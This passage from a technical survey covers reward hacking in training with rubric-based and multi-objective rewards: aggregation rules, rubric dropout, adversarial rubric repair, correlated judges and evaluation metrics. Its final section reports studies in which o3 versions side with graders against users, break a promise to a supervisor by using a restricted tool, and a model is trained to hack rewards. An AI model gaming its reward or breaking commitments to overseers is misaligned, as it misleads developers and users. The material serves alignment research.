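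The first change added 13.4 points to a reward out of 100, and the second subtracted only 0.2. Even if the trained model had failed every criterion about things to avoid, it would have lost only 4.4 points compared with the starting model. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that it is much easier to list in a rubric what an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

They caution that this evidence is correlational. They didn't retrain with a different balance of criteria, and they ran each configuration only once. For a given prompt, answers that included more of the listed items tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). But the proportion of false claims was unrelated to how many listed items an answer included. The extra errors may therefore come mostly from answers making more claims, rather than from each claim being less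 reliable.

### Changing how the criteria are combined

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests a different explanation by keeping the criteria the same and changing the aggregation rule. It trains a 4-billion-parameter model and measures coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria for each question. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria not used in training, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral.

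Before any training, the paper edits the starting model's answers to 300 medical prompts and records how the reward changes, in points out of 100:

| Edit | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Name an item from the rubric without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.0 |

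Deleting the key advice lowers the weighted sum less than a mere rewording raises it, and naming one more item raises it by several times the amount lost.

ProRubric, the paper's method, gathers the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical decision, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets all the criteria in that group. In the fever example, the first four criteria could form a safety group worth 23 points and the last four a home-care group worth 12. The short answer would then score 0.66 and the long one 0.34.

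Grouping also changes which improvements are worth making. Suppose a group has four equally weighted criteria, and the policy meets each of the first three half the time, independently. Meeting the fourth then earns the group's weight one time in eight, so on average it adds half as much reward as under a plain sum. If the policy meets each of the first three 90% of the time, meeting the fourth earns the group's weight 73% of the time and adds nearly three times as much reward as under the sum.

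A language model rewrites each group as one paragraph and adds a failure clause, which names a fault that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. The judge then gives one verdict per group. The table shows the results of training, averaged over three runs:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
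| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, KL coefficient 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Cutting the length of answers by 42% recovered almost none. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing credit for formatting and duplicates didn't help either. The KL penalty preserved appropriateness mainly by keeping the model close to where it started.

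Requiring every criterion in a group to be met doesn't seem essential, because a single overall score for the list worked just as well. Under all the successful rules, no criterion earns points by itself. Removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

The model's answers were still far less appropriate after training with ProRubric than before. Points from different groups still add up, so the policy can still raise its score by adding material, and its answers grew from 3,000 to 9,800 characters. Supervised training on good example answers, without reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness to 66.3 and matched ProRubric's coverage, although it lowered scores on two tests of medical and scientific knowledge.

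The measured damage also depends on the judge. Under the paper's main judge, training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points, but a judge from the same family as the training judge measured a drop of 8.2 points. The main judge's agreement with physicians was 0.62, close to the 0.65 among physicians, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. When two judges compared answers without a rubric, both preferred the starting model to the one trained on the weighted sum, but they disagreed on whether ProRubric's model was better than the starting model.

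### Scoring a random part of the rubric

Rubric Dropout (Yang, Guo and colleagues) leaves out a random subset of the rubric's criteria at each training step, typically 30% or 50%. It scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a summary, then earns points only some of the time.

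Randomly omitting criteria does not change what the reward favours on average, because the expected advantages, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, stay proportional to those under the full rubric. The method only adds noise, and it adds more when a response's lead comes from a single criterion. Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on one criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both leads average 2 points, but the first has a standard deviation of 2 and the second a standard deviation of 1. The team suggests that this noise slows the learning of narrow tricks, but calls this an intuition, not an established mechanism. The same noise would affect the urgent-care criterion in the fever example, the only one on which the short answer beats the long one. A developer could exempt critical criteria from omission,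 but the team has not tested this.

They trained models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another company also scored the models' answers to new questions. With the full rubric, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by 22 points from its peak. The next table gives that judge's average scores for the same model over steps 400 to 600:

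| Criteria left out | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |

Dropout hardly changed the peak scores but slowed the decline that followed. In medicine, leaving out 60% of the criteria lowered the score to 27.7, perhaps because the remaining criteria were too few to describe a good answer.

The medical gains may be due to chance. The team trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with 50% dropout. One run scored 26.2 and the other 23.1, while the only run without dropout scored 23.2. The 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance, but it also comes from single runs.

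Dropping criteria one by one works less well when several of them repeat the same requirement. A medical rubric in the paper has 16 criteria for a question about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. Three of them say, in different words, that the injury becomes rare after age five. Dropping each criterion with 50% probability removes all three only one time in eight. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together, so at the same rate it removes all three half the time.

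The 16 criteria form five such groups, with 4, 3, 3, 2 and 4 members. If the criteria within each group always got the same verdict and the groups were independent, the rubric would have 4.7 effective dimensions by the participation ratio. The criteria also conflict, since two require a brief answer about age and another requires a numbered list of anatomical factors.

Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of subject and model size. The largest gain was for the 4-billion-parameter medical model, which was trained twice with each method. That gain comes from the later pair of runs, and in the earlier pair Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower. The team also tried POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which responses to the same prompt differ most. It scored 27.0 on the medical subject, compared with 28.2 for the unchanged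 rubric. The team suggests that POW3R puts more pressure on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit.

### Attacking and repairing a rubric before training

Another approach is to look for flaws in the rubric before the policy can exploit them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A rubric that checks only the name of the capital gives this answer full marks.

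The RubricArmor method has a language model write a bad answer that meets every criterion in the rubric. A second model checks that the answer has a serious flaw, and a third revises the rubric. The revision is accepted only if the bad answer now fails a criterion and a reviewing model confirms that the valid criteria remain. The cycle repeats up to seven times and stops early after three rounds without an accepted revision.

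The team tested the repaired rubrics on pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. The rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one pass and 74.0% for the best earlier method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible flaws instead of writing the bad answer. The average number of criteria on one set of tests rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than a longer list.

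The team then trained three small models on rubrics for 2,000 real user requests. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, but often by a small margin. For example, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with RubricArmor had a length-adjusted win rate of 42.4%, against 42.2% with the next-best rubrics and 40.0% before training. The advantage held after adjusting for length and style, which suggests that the gains came from more than padding. The team didn't track the rubric score against a reference judge during training, so they have no direct evidence that the repaired rubrics reduced hacking.

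### Do more criteria make hacking harder or easier?

Adding criteria has three effects, which can work against each other. One is that it can extend coverage, so that faults the rubric used to miss now lower the score. This helps only if the new criteria concern qualities that the policy would otherwise neglect. For example, adding thirty more facts to mention would make a medical rubric longer without discouraging rambling.

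Each new criterion also gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If each criterion has a 5% chance of being easy to fool, a rubric with 7 criteria has a 30% chance of containing at least one that is, and a rubric with 30 has a 79% chance. In both cases, the policy can exploit an expected 5% of the total weight, if the criteria are weighted equally and the judge is no less accurate on a longer list. Strong judges may be able to maintain their accuracy on longer lists. When Mahmoud and colleagues had their judges grade each criterion separately instead of all at once, agreement with medical experts changed by less than 1.5 points.

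Averaging more criteria reduces error less when the judge's errors are correlated across criteria. For example, a judge that accepts any mention of a topic would make the same mistake on many criteria. If the correlation is 0.3, then by the earlier formula for ensembles, averaging 7 equally weighted criteria leaves 40% of a single criterion's error variance, and averaging 30 still leaves 32%. Near-duplicate criteria also give extra weight to whatever they repeat, which makes it easier for a response to compensate for missing a critical criterion.

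Only a few experiments have varied the number of criteria. *RubricRL* (2025) used 4 to 12 per prompt to train an image generator. Results improved up to 10 and were slightly worse at 12, which the paper attributes to redundant or barely relevant criteria. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried a wider range with an 8-billion-parameter model. The first two tests in the table involve searching for information, and the other two test expert knowledge and reasoning:

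| Criteria per rubric | ResearchQA | DRBench | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–8 | 70.2 | 39.2 | 57.0 | 77.5 |
| 15–25 | 62.2 | 37.3 | 52.0 | 74.0 |
| 25–30 | 70.3 | 41.7 | 55.5 | 71.3 |
| 40–50 | 71.9 | 41.6 | 54.0 | 73.3 |

The paper concludes that long rubrics suit research tasks and short ones suit expert reasoning. The shortest rubrics gave the highest scores on both reasoning tests, but the evidence that research tasks benefit steadily from longer rubrics is weak, since scores fell sharply before recovering as length increased. Both papers measured final quality, not the gap between the training score and a reference judge, so neither shows directly whether longer rubrics are easier to hack.

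Yang, Guo and colleagues changed how many criteria counted at each step, but the policy was still trained on the whole rubric over time. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reduced the number of separately rewarded units from about 30 to between two and five without changing the underlying requirements. This reduced the damage, which suggests that adding up many small rewards is itself part of the problem. With a single unit, appropriateness was just as high but coverage was lower, probably because about two thirds of the groups of responses had identical rewards and so provided no training signal.

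Neither Mahmoud and colleagues nor Wang, Hao and colleagues varied the number of criteria, and RubricArmor barely changed it, so their results don't show how that number affects overoptimisation. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, science rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria and those for other subjects averaged 27 to 32. On a measure of appropriateness that applies to any subject, training on the weighted sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, and raised them by 16.0 in creative and practical writing. The losses did not consistently increase with the number of criteria, but the subjects also differed in their tasks and kinds of criteria, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the number.

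Training on short rubrics can also favour easy criteria. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on rubrics with about seven expert-written criteria each. Style and format improved most, while the model still missed some criteria about content and facts.

The number of criteria seems to matter less than what they cover and how they are combined, although nobody has yet varied the number alone while measuring reward hacking.

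### Choices for someone writing a rubric

The rubric's writer first has to choose how to score a requirement that no other criterion should outweigh. They can withhold the rest of the score unless the response meets that requirement, or group it with other criteria and award points only if the response meets them all. Raising its weight is less reliable, as the reweighted medical rubric showed.

Deciding how finely to divide the other criteria is harder. The most common judge error was to give credit for a compound criterion when only part of it was met, so it helps to split "recommends a test and explains why" into two. But a policy can then earn the point for the recommendation and skip the explanation. Marking the two parts separately and giving credit only when both are met would avoid both problems.

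The right level of detail also depends on the judge. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) argues that finer criteria bring their full benefit only if the judge can apply them reliably. In one case it describes, a rubric generator trained with a small judge learned to write more precise criteria than generators trained with larger judges, and its criteria produced better policies. A stronger judge is still worth paying for if the budget allows, since it roughly halved the fall in overall quality in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs.

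Most rubrics give too little weight to things the model should avoid, but generic warnings may achieve little. *Rubrics as Rewards* found that leaving out machine-written criteria about pitfalls made almost no difference, possibly because they were too vague or irrelevant. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one extra criterion worked much better. It required answers to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking, and it raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 under the weighted sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 under ProRubric. But the judge applied it crudely. The paper's main judge reviewed a sample of the starting model's answers that had failed this criterion and found 52% of the failures unwarranted.

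Duplicates are easier to deal with, since the writer can merge criteria that ask for the same thing.

Developers can also let the rubric change during training. *MetaRubric* revises criteria in response to the policy's errors, while preserving what the original rubric was meant to require. This can catch tricks that appear only after training has begun, but developers also need a fixed outside test, because scores from different versions of a rubric aren't comparable.

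A few edits to existing answers can reveal a bad rubric before training starts, whatever the design. To test the fever rubric, its writer could take a good answer, delete the sentence about urgent care, add a paragraph on light clothing and have the judge score both versions. If the edited answer scores higher, the rubric needs to change.

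## Judging whether the trained model is better

A policy's combined score rises when training succeeds and usually when it fails, so developers can't use it to tell whether the responses have improved. They need more detailed records, other models to compare with the policy, and judges that weren't used in training.

### Save the reward profile of every response

Averages don't show which rewards occur together, so developers should save every reward for every response from the first training step. Li and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on correctness and brevity with TAG, their gated reward. After training, 28% of its answers were correct and 55% were short. Those averages are consistent with any share of short wrong answers from 27% to 55%. The individual records showed that the share was 39%, compared with 7% after training on correctness alone.

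Yuan and colleagues track a similar share for their three maths rewards. It is the fraction of responses with the profile [0,1,1], which are wrong but get full marks for format and length. To use this measure, the developer has to know in advance which profile is the shortcut and set cut-offs for any graded rewards.

Suppose a policy answers five health questions. A judge checks whether each answer gives correct advice, cites a source and includes a warning, in that order, and each check is worth a third of the score. A reference judge applies the same checks, and the two judges agree about the answers from before training:

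| Question | Before training | After, training judge | After, reference judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [1,0,0] | [1,1,0] | [1,1,1] |
| 2 | [0,1,0] | [1,1,1] | [0,1,1] |
| 3 | [1,0,1] | [0,1,1] | [0,1,1] |
| 4 | [0,0,1] | [0,1,1] | [0,0,1] |
| 5 | [1,1,0] | [0,1,0] | [0,1,0] |

According to the training judge, the answers passed 7 of 15 checks before training and 10 afterwards, but the number with correct advice fell from three to two. Answers 3 and 4 now have the shortcut profile, so the shortcut share has risen from zero to 40%. But answer 4 was already wrong and has only gained a source, so a rising shortcut share doesn't always mean that correctness has fallen.

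### Compare with the starting model and a run on the primary reward

A trained policy can beat the starting model and still be much worse than it should be. In the brevity experiment of Li and colleagues, bare guesses still beat the untrained model, and only a comparison with the run trained on correctness alone showed how much the brevity reward had hurt performance.

The starting score also depends on the token limit. Li and colleagues found that an untrained 30-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 5% with a limit of 512 tokens, 54% with 4,096 and 68% with 8,192. A policy can therefore seem to get better at mathematics when it has only learned to finish within the limit. To check for this, a developer can also test the starting model with a generous limit.

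Comparing the model with one trained on the primary reward alone won't expose a faulty correctness checker, because both models may exploit it. On very hard tasks, accuracy may also be too low to fall much. When a Llama model collapsed into guessing on such tasks, it lost little accuracy, but its median answer length was only eight tokens.

The comparison should use checkpoints from the same training steps. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, for example, Rubric Dropout made little difference to the best checkpoints and helped only later in training. Comparing the best checkpoints shows only how well each method would do if the developer always knew when to stop.

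### Count the responses that improve on every reward

An average reward can rise even when one reward falls, if another rises enough to make up for it. To detect this, Ba and colleagues compare each of the trained model's samples with the starting model's sample for the same prompt. The joint domination rate is the share of comparisons in which the trained model's sample scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. The joint collapse rate is the share in which the starting model's sample does.

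In the health example, the training judge's scores give a joint domination rate of 60% (answers 1, 2 and 4) and a joint collapse rate of 20% (answer 5). Answer 3 lost its correct advice and gained a source, so it counts towards neither. Answer 4's scores from the reference judge haven't changed, so the joint domination rate by that judge's scores is 40%.

The joint domination rate depends heavily on the number of rewards and the correlation between them. If each of four rewards improves on 80% of samples, all four improve on 0.8⁴ = 41% of samples when they are independent, and on 80% when they always improve on the same samples. The next table gives the rate for other numbers of rewards. Its middle column assumes that the changes in the rewards are jointly normal, with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair.

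| Rewards | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Moving together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 69% | 80% |
| 4 | 41% | 56% | 80% |
| 10 | 11% | 38% | 80% |

Rates of joint domination and joint collapse are not comparable between studies with different sets of rewards, because both depend on how correlated the rewards are. If each of four rewards falls on 20% of samples, all four fall on 0.16% of samples when they are independent and on 20% when they always fall together. With four independent rewards, a policy no better than the starting model would raise all four on about 6% of samples by chance and lower all four on another 6%, so the two rates need to be read together.

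A joint rate can be compared with the product of the win rates for the separate rewards, which is the rate expected if wins on each reward were independent. For PG-OT, the method of Ba and colleagues, the product of the four win rates is 12.9% and the joint domination rate was 17.1%, so wins on the different rewards were somewhat positively correlated.

The same check points to a probable error in their results. The model they trained on the HP reward alone beat the starting model on 52.5% of samples for ICT and 90.3% for HP. Barring exact ties, it must have won on both rewards for at least 42.7% of samples, but the paper reports 36.2%. For the other models with both win rates reported, this joint rate is within 2.3 percentage points of the product of the two win rates. That product is 47.3% for the HP model, close to PG-OT's joint rate of 48.0%. PG-OT's apparent 12-point lead on these two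 rewards may therefore be mostly due to an error in the table.

Neither rate measures how large the changes are. Both are also subject to any fault that the rewards share, so a distorted image that scores higher on every reward counts as an improvement.

### Circular tests

A test is circular when the reward model used in training also grades the result. In Yuan and colleagues' open-ended chat experiment, for example, ArmoRM supplied both the training rewards and the final scores. Only the test prompts were new, taken from three other collections. A Llama model's average score rose from 77.8 before training to 81.0 with fixed weights and 81.6 with AMRP, their adaptive method.

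Testing on the new prompts shows whether what the policy learned carries over to other requests, but not whether ArmoRM's scores are right. Suppose a reward model gives half a point too much to any answer with a list, and training raises the share of answers with lists from 10% to 90%. The average score then rises by 0.4 points on both old and new prompts, even if nothing else about the answers changes.

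A circular test can still show which method raises the training reward most. AMRP's extra 0.6 points mean it optimised ArmoRM's scores slightly better than fixed weights did. If those scores no longer reflect quality, optimising them better could make the policy worse.

Some tests are partly circular, such as those whose judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward model. Joint domination rates are also circular if they are calculated from the training rewards.

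### Score the responses with judges from other model families

A reference judge scores far fewer responses than the training judge, so it can be much more expensive. Yang and colleagues chose one from another company that cost 20 times as much per token. Late in training, the average training reward was about 98% in all three main medical runs with the largest model, while the reference judge's scores on new questions ranged from 28% to 30%. The training reward was therefore no use for telling which run was best.

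The gap between proxy and reference is the training judge's score minus the reference judge's score for the same responses. In the health example, it is 10/15 − 9/15, or 7 percentage points. The training judge passed two checks that the reference judge failed and failed one that the reference judge passed, so its errors partly cancel. The overclaim fraction counts only the wrongly passed checks, which are 2 of 15, or 13%.

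The direction of a judge's errors matters because a policy can exploit errors that give undeserved credit. Mahmoud and colleagues compared possible training judges with the majority verdict of three stronger models. On science questions, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 19.8% of criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions, the figures were 37.1% and 1.0%.

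During training, Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the exploitation rate, which is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that the reference judges reject. In the example, if the "before" column is the previous checkpoint, the training judge newly credited five checks and the reference judge rejects two of them, so the rate is 40%. This measure focuses on what the policy has just learned, but it misses errors that the training judge has made all along. Mahmoud and colleagues count a rejection only when all three reference judges agree, so their figures probably understate the problem.

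The size of the gap depends on how strict each judge is, so Yang and colleagues look only at whether the two scores diverge. They argue that a fixed bias can't make one score fall while the other rises, which is true of a judge that is equally harsh on every answer. But if a judge always deducts a point for a list, its scores will fall as lists become more common, even though its bias hasn't changed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't rule out a reference judge whose errors change with the policy, so they also examined which criteria the training judge overclaimed and how the answers changed.

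These measures can also miss a loss on one reward when gains on the others outweigh it. In the example, the reference judge's total rises from 7 to 9 out of 15, but the number of answers with correct advice falls from three to one. The developer therefore needs the reference judge's score for each reward as well as the total.

### A warning sign that needs no judge

Reference judges are expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the self-internalisation gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its instructions. The developer then calculates how probable those same answers are under the policy with and without the rubric:

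gap = average log probability per token without the rubric − average with it

If the averages are −0.90 and −0.60, the gap is −0.30. As the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it, the gap moves towards zero. If the gap reaches −0.15 and then widens to −0.20 while the training score keeps rising, the policy is probably learning to exploit the judge.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured this gap on 300 prompts, with ten answers to each. The gap's correlation with the reference judges' score was between 0.91 and 0.97 in each of their four main runs. The gap was smallest within 100 steps of that score's peak, which makes it a rough guide to the peak in a medical run of about 450 steps.

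The measure can't detect faults in the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the measure kept improving until the end, although judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the starting model's answers.

### Judges share each other's errors

Using several judges helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences, saying whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the effective number of independent votes is

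k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. This calculation uses the reciprocal of the earlier formula for ensembles. At the same correlation, three judges would be equivalent to 1.7 independent votes, and no number of judges would be equivalent to more than 2.6.

The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. When all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. On a separate task of choosing the better of two responses, the nine judges were again worth about two independent votes.

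Some of these shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with a narrow human majority. But in Kohli's analysis, how much people disagreed about each pair explained less than 14% of the shortfall. The panel included older models such as GPT-4o, so newer judges' errors may be more or less correlated.

A judge can also share a bias with a reward model. Ba and colleagues scored their images with several reward models not used in training. On one of them, ImgReward, the starting model averaged 1.150, a model trained on HPS alone averaged 1.179 and PG-OT averaged 1.181, so training on HPS appeared to work almost as well as PG-OT. But people comparing images for a different set of prompts preferred PG-OT's to the HPS model's 74% of the time. Scores from PickScore, another outside reward model, were consistent with that preference, as the average fell from 22.74 to 22.69 after training on HPS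 but rose to 22.82 with PG-OT.

If the developer had averaged ImgReward and PickScore, they could easily have missed this disagreement. Reporting each judge separately and inspecting the responses on which they differ is more useful. The judges' errors could also become more correlated as a policy learns to exploit one of them, which would lower the effective number of votes after training. Neither Kohli nor Ba and colleagues measured whether this happens.

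### Judge without the training criteria, and ask people

Judges also need to compare responses without the training rubric, to catch faults that it leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the same judges compare the same answers with and without the rubric, so any difference between the results comes from the rubric. When judged without it, even the best trained policy, from the run on science questions with the strong training judge, won only 37.6% of comparisons with its starting model.

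Without a rubric, a judge applies its own standards, which may include a preference for long or short answers. Such preferences are easier to see when the judge rates accuracy, relevance and brevity separately than when it gives a single verdict.

People should check a sample of these judgements, comparing pairs of responses in random order without knowing which model wrote which. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 10 percentage points, and with 400 it is about 5. It is also worth checking responses on which the judges disagree or the training score is unusually high, but these should stay out of the win rate because they aren't a random sample.

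People are also an imperfect standard, since they often prefer longer answers and may not notice a medical error outside their own field. The reference judges of Mahmoud and colleagues matched expert graders about as well as experts match each other (a score of roughly 80 out of 100). That supports using such judges for most of the grading, but it doesn't show that they remain as accurate on answers from a policy trained to score well with a similar judge.

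### Repeat the training, and let it run longer

Testing on more prompts reduces the uncertainty about one trained model, but doesn't show whether another training run would give the same result. Suppose final scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one run of each method, the difference in scores has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so a 3-point lead could easily be chance. With five runs of each, the standard deviation of the difference in averages falls to 1.3 points, and a 3-point lead is fairly strong evidence.

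Some failures appear only late in training, like the collapse of the 30-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues trained. Developers should therefore train for longer than planned at least once to see whether the model's quality declines.

Few studies do all of this. The table covers the main ones that track or compare reward hacking:

| Study | Rewards trained together | Policy size (parameters) | Runs per setting |
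|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 2, or 3 in one test | 1.7 to 30 billion | 1 reported |
| Yuan and colleagues | 2 or 3 | 4 to 8 billion | 1 |
| Ba and colleagues | 4 | One image generator | 1 reported |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | 1 rubric score | 7 to 32 billion | 1 |
| Yang and colleagues | 1 rubric score | 1.7 to 8 billion | 1, occasionally 2 |

Some other experiments repeated their training, including the tool-calling runs of Liu and colleagues, who trained five times.

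None of the studies in the table trained a policy on more than four separate learned reward models. Yuan and colleagues leave larger and more strongly conflicting sets of rewards for future work. *One Model for All* (2026) trains language models on up to three objectives, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Its test with six objectives uses a simple game instead, in which a small network moves through a branching tree to collect fruit containing different amounts of six nutrients. It repeats this test with five random seeds, but the nutrient values are the real goal, so the policy has no faulty reward model to exploit.

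How overoptimisation changes with ten or more separate learned rewards is still unknown, though some experiments come close to testing it. Hu and colleagues used seven rewards for programming, where tests can check the result. ArmoRM combines 19 learned scores, but they all come from one network and share many of its errors. Rubrics can have dozens of criteria, but a single judge usually scores them all.

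### Testing why the policy behaves well

A policy that passes all these tests may be doing what users want or what it believes its grader rewards. Scores can't distinguish the two when both lead to the same response. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated them by changing a model's beliefs about its grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

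They trained two copies of the model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the team calculated

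grader gap = share using comprehensions when graders like them − share when graders dislike them

If the shares are 70% and 20%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. Both sets of documents discuss both styles, so exposure to comprehensions alone shouldn't produce a large gap.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt works less well, because models can recognise the test. In one transcript, a model decided to follow the user because graders would reward that. Reading a model's reasoning can also miss attempts to please the grader. In tests designed to reveal such attempts, two versions of OpenAI's o3 reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took final actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

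Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of o3 saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers, though the strength of this trend varied between evaluations. Their preferences between other parties changed much less.

In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its task. One copy of the model had trained on documents saying that graders reward finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy had trained on documents saying the reverse. A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that graders reward finishing, and 9% when it had learned that they reward honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%.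 Both rates for the early version were well below its rate before it trained on the documents, perhaps because reading about honesty made it more honest. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes tests on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research had trained a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards, and its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. Three other models were trained to please users, graders and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, each showed the largest gap in favour of the party it was trained to please.

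Højmark and colleagues recommend testing models this way both during and after training. The test shows whose preferences a model follows, but it doesn't identify which of several rewards the model exploits. A small grader gap also doesn't rule out reward hacking, because a model can habitually hack its rewards regardless of the grader, for instance by always skipping difficult tests.
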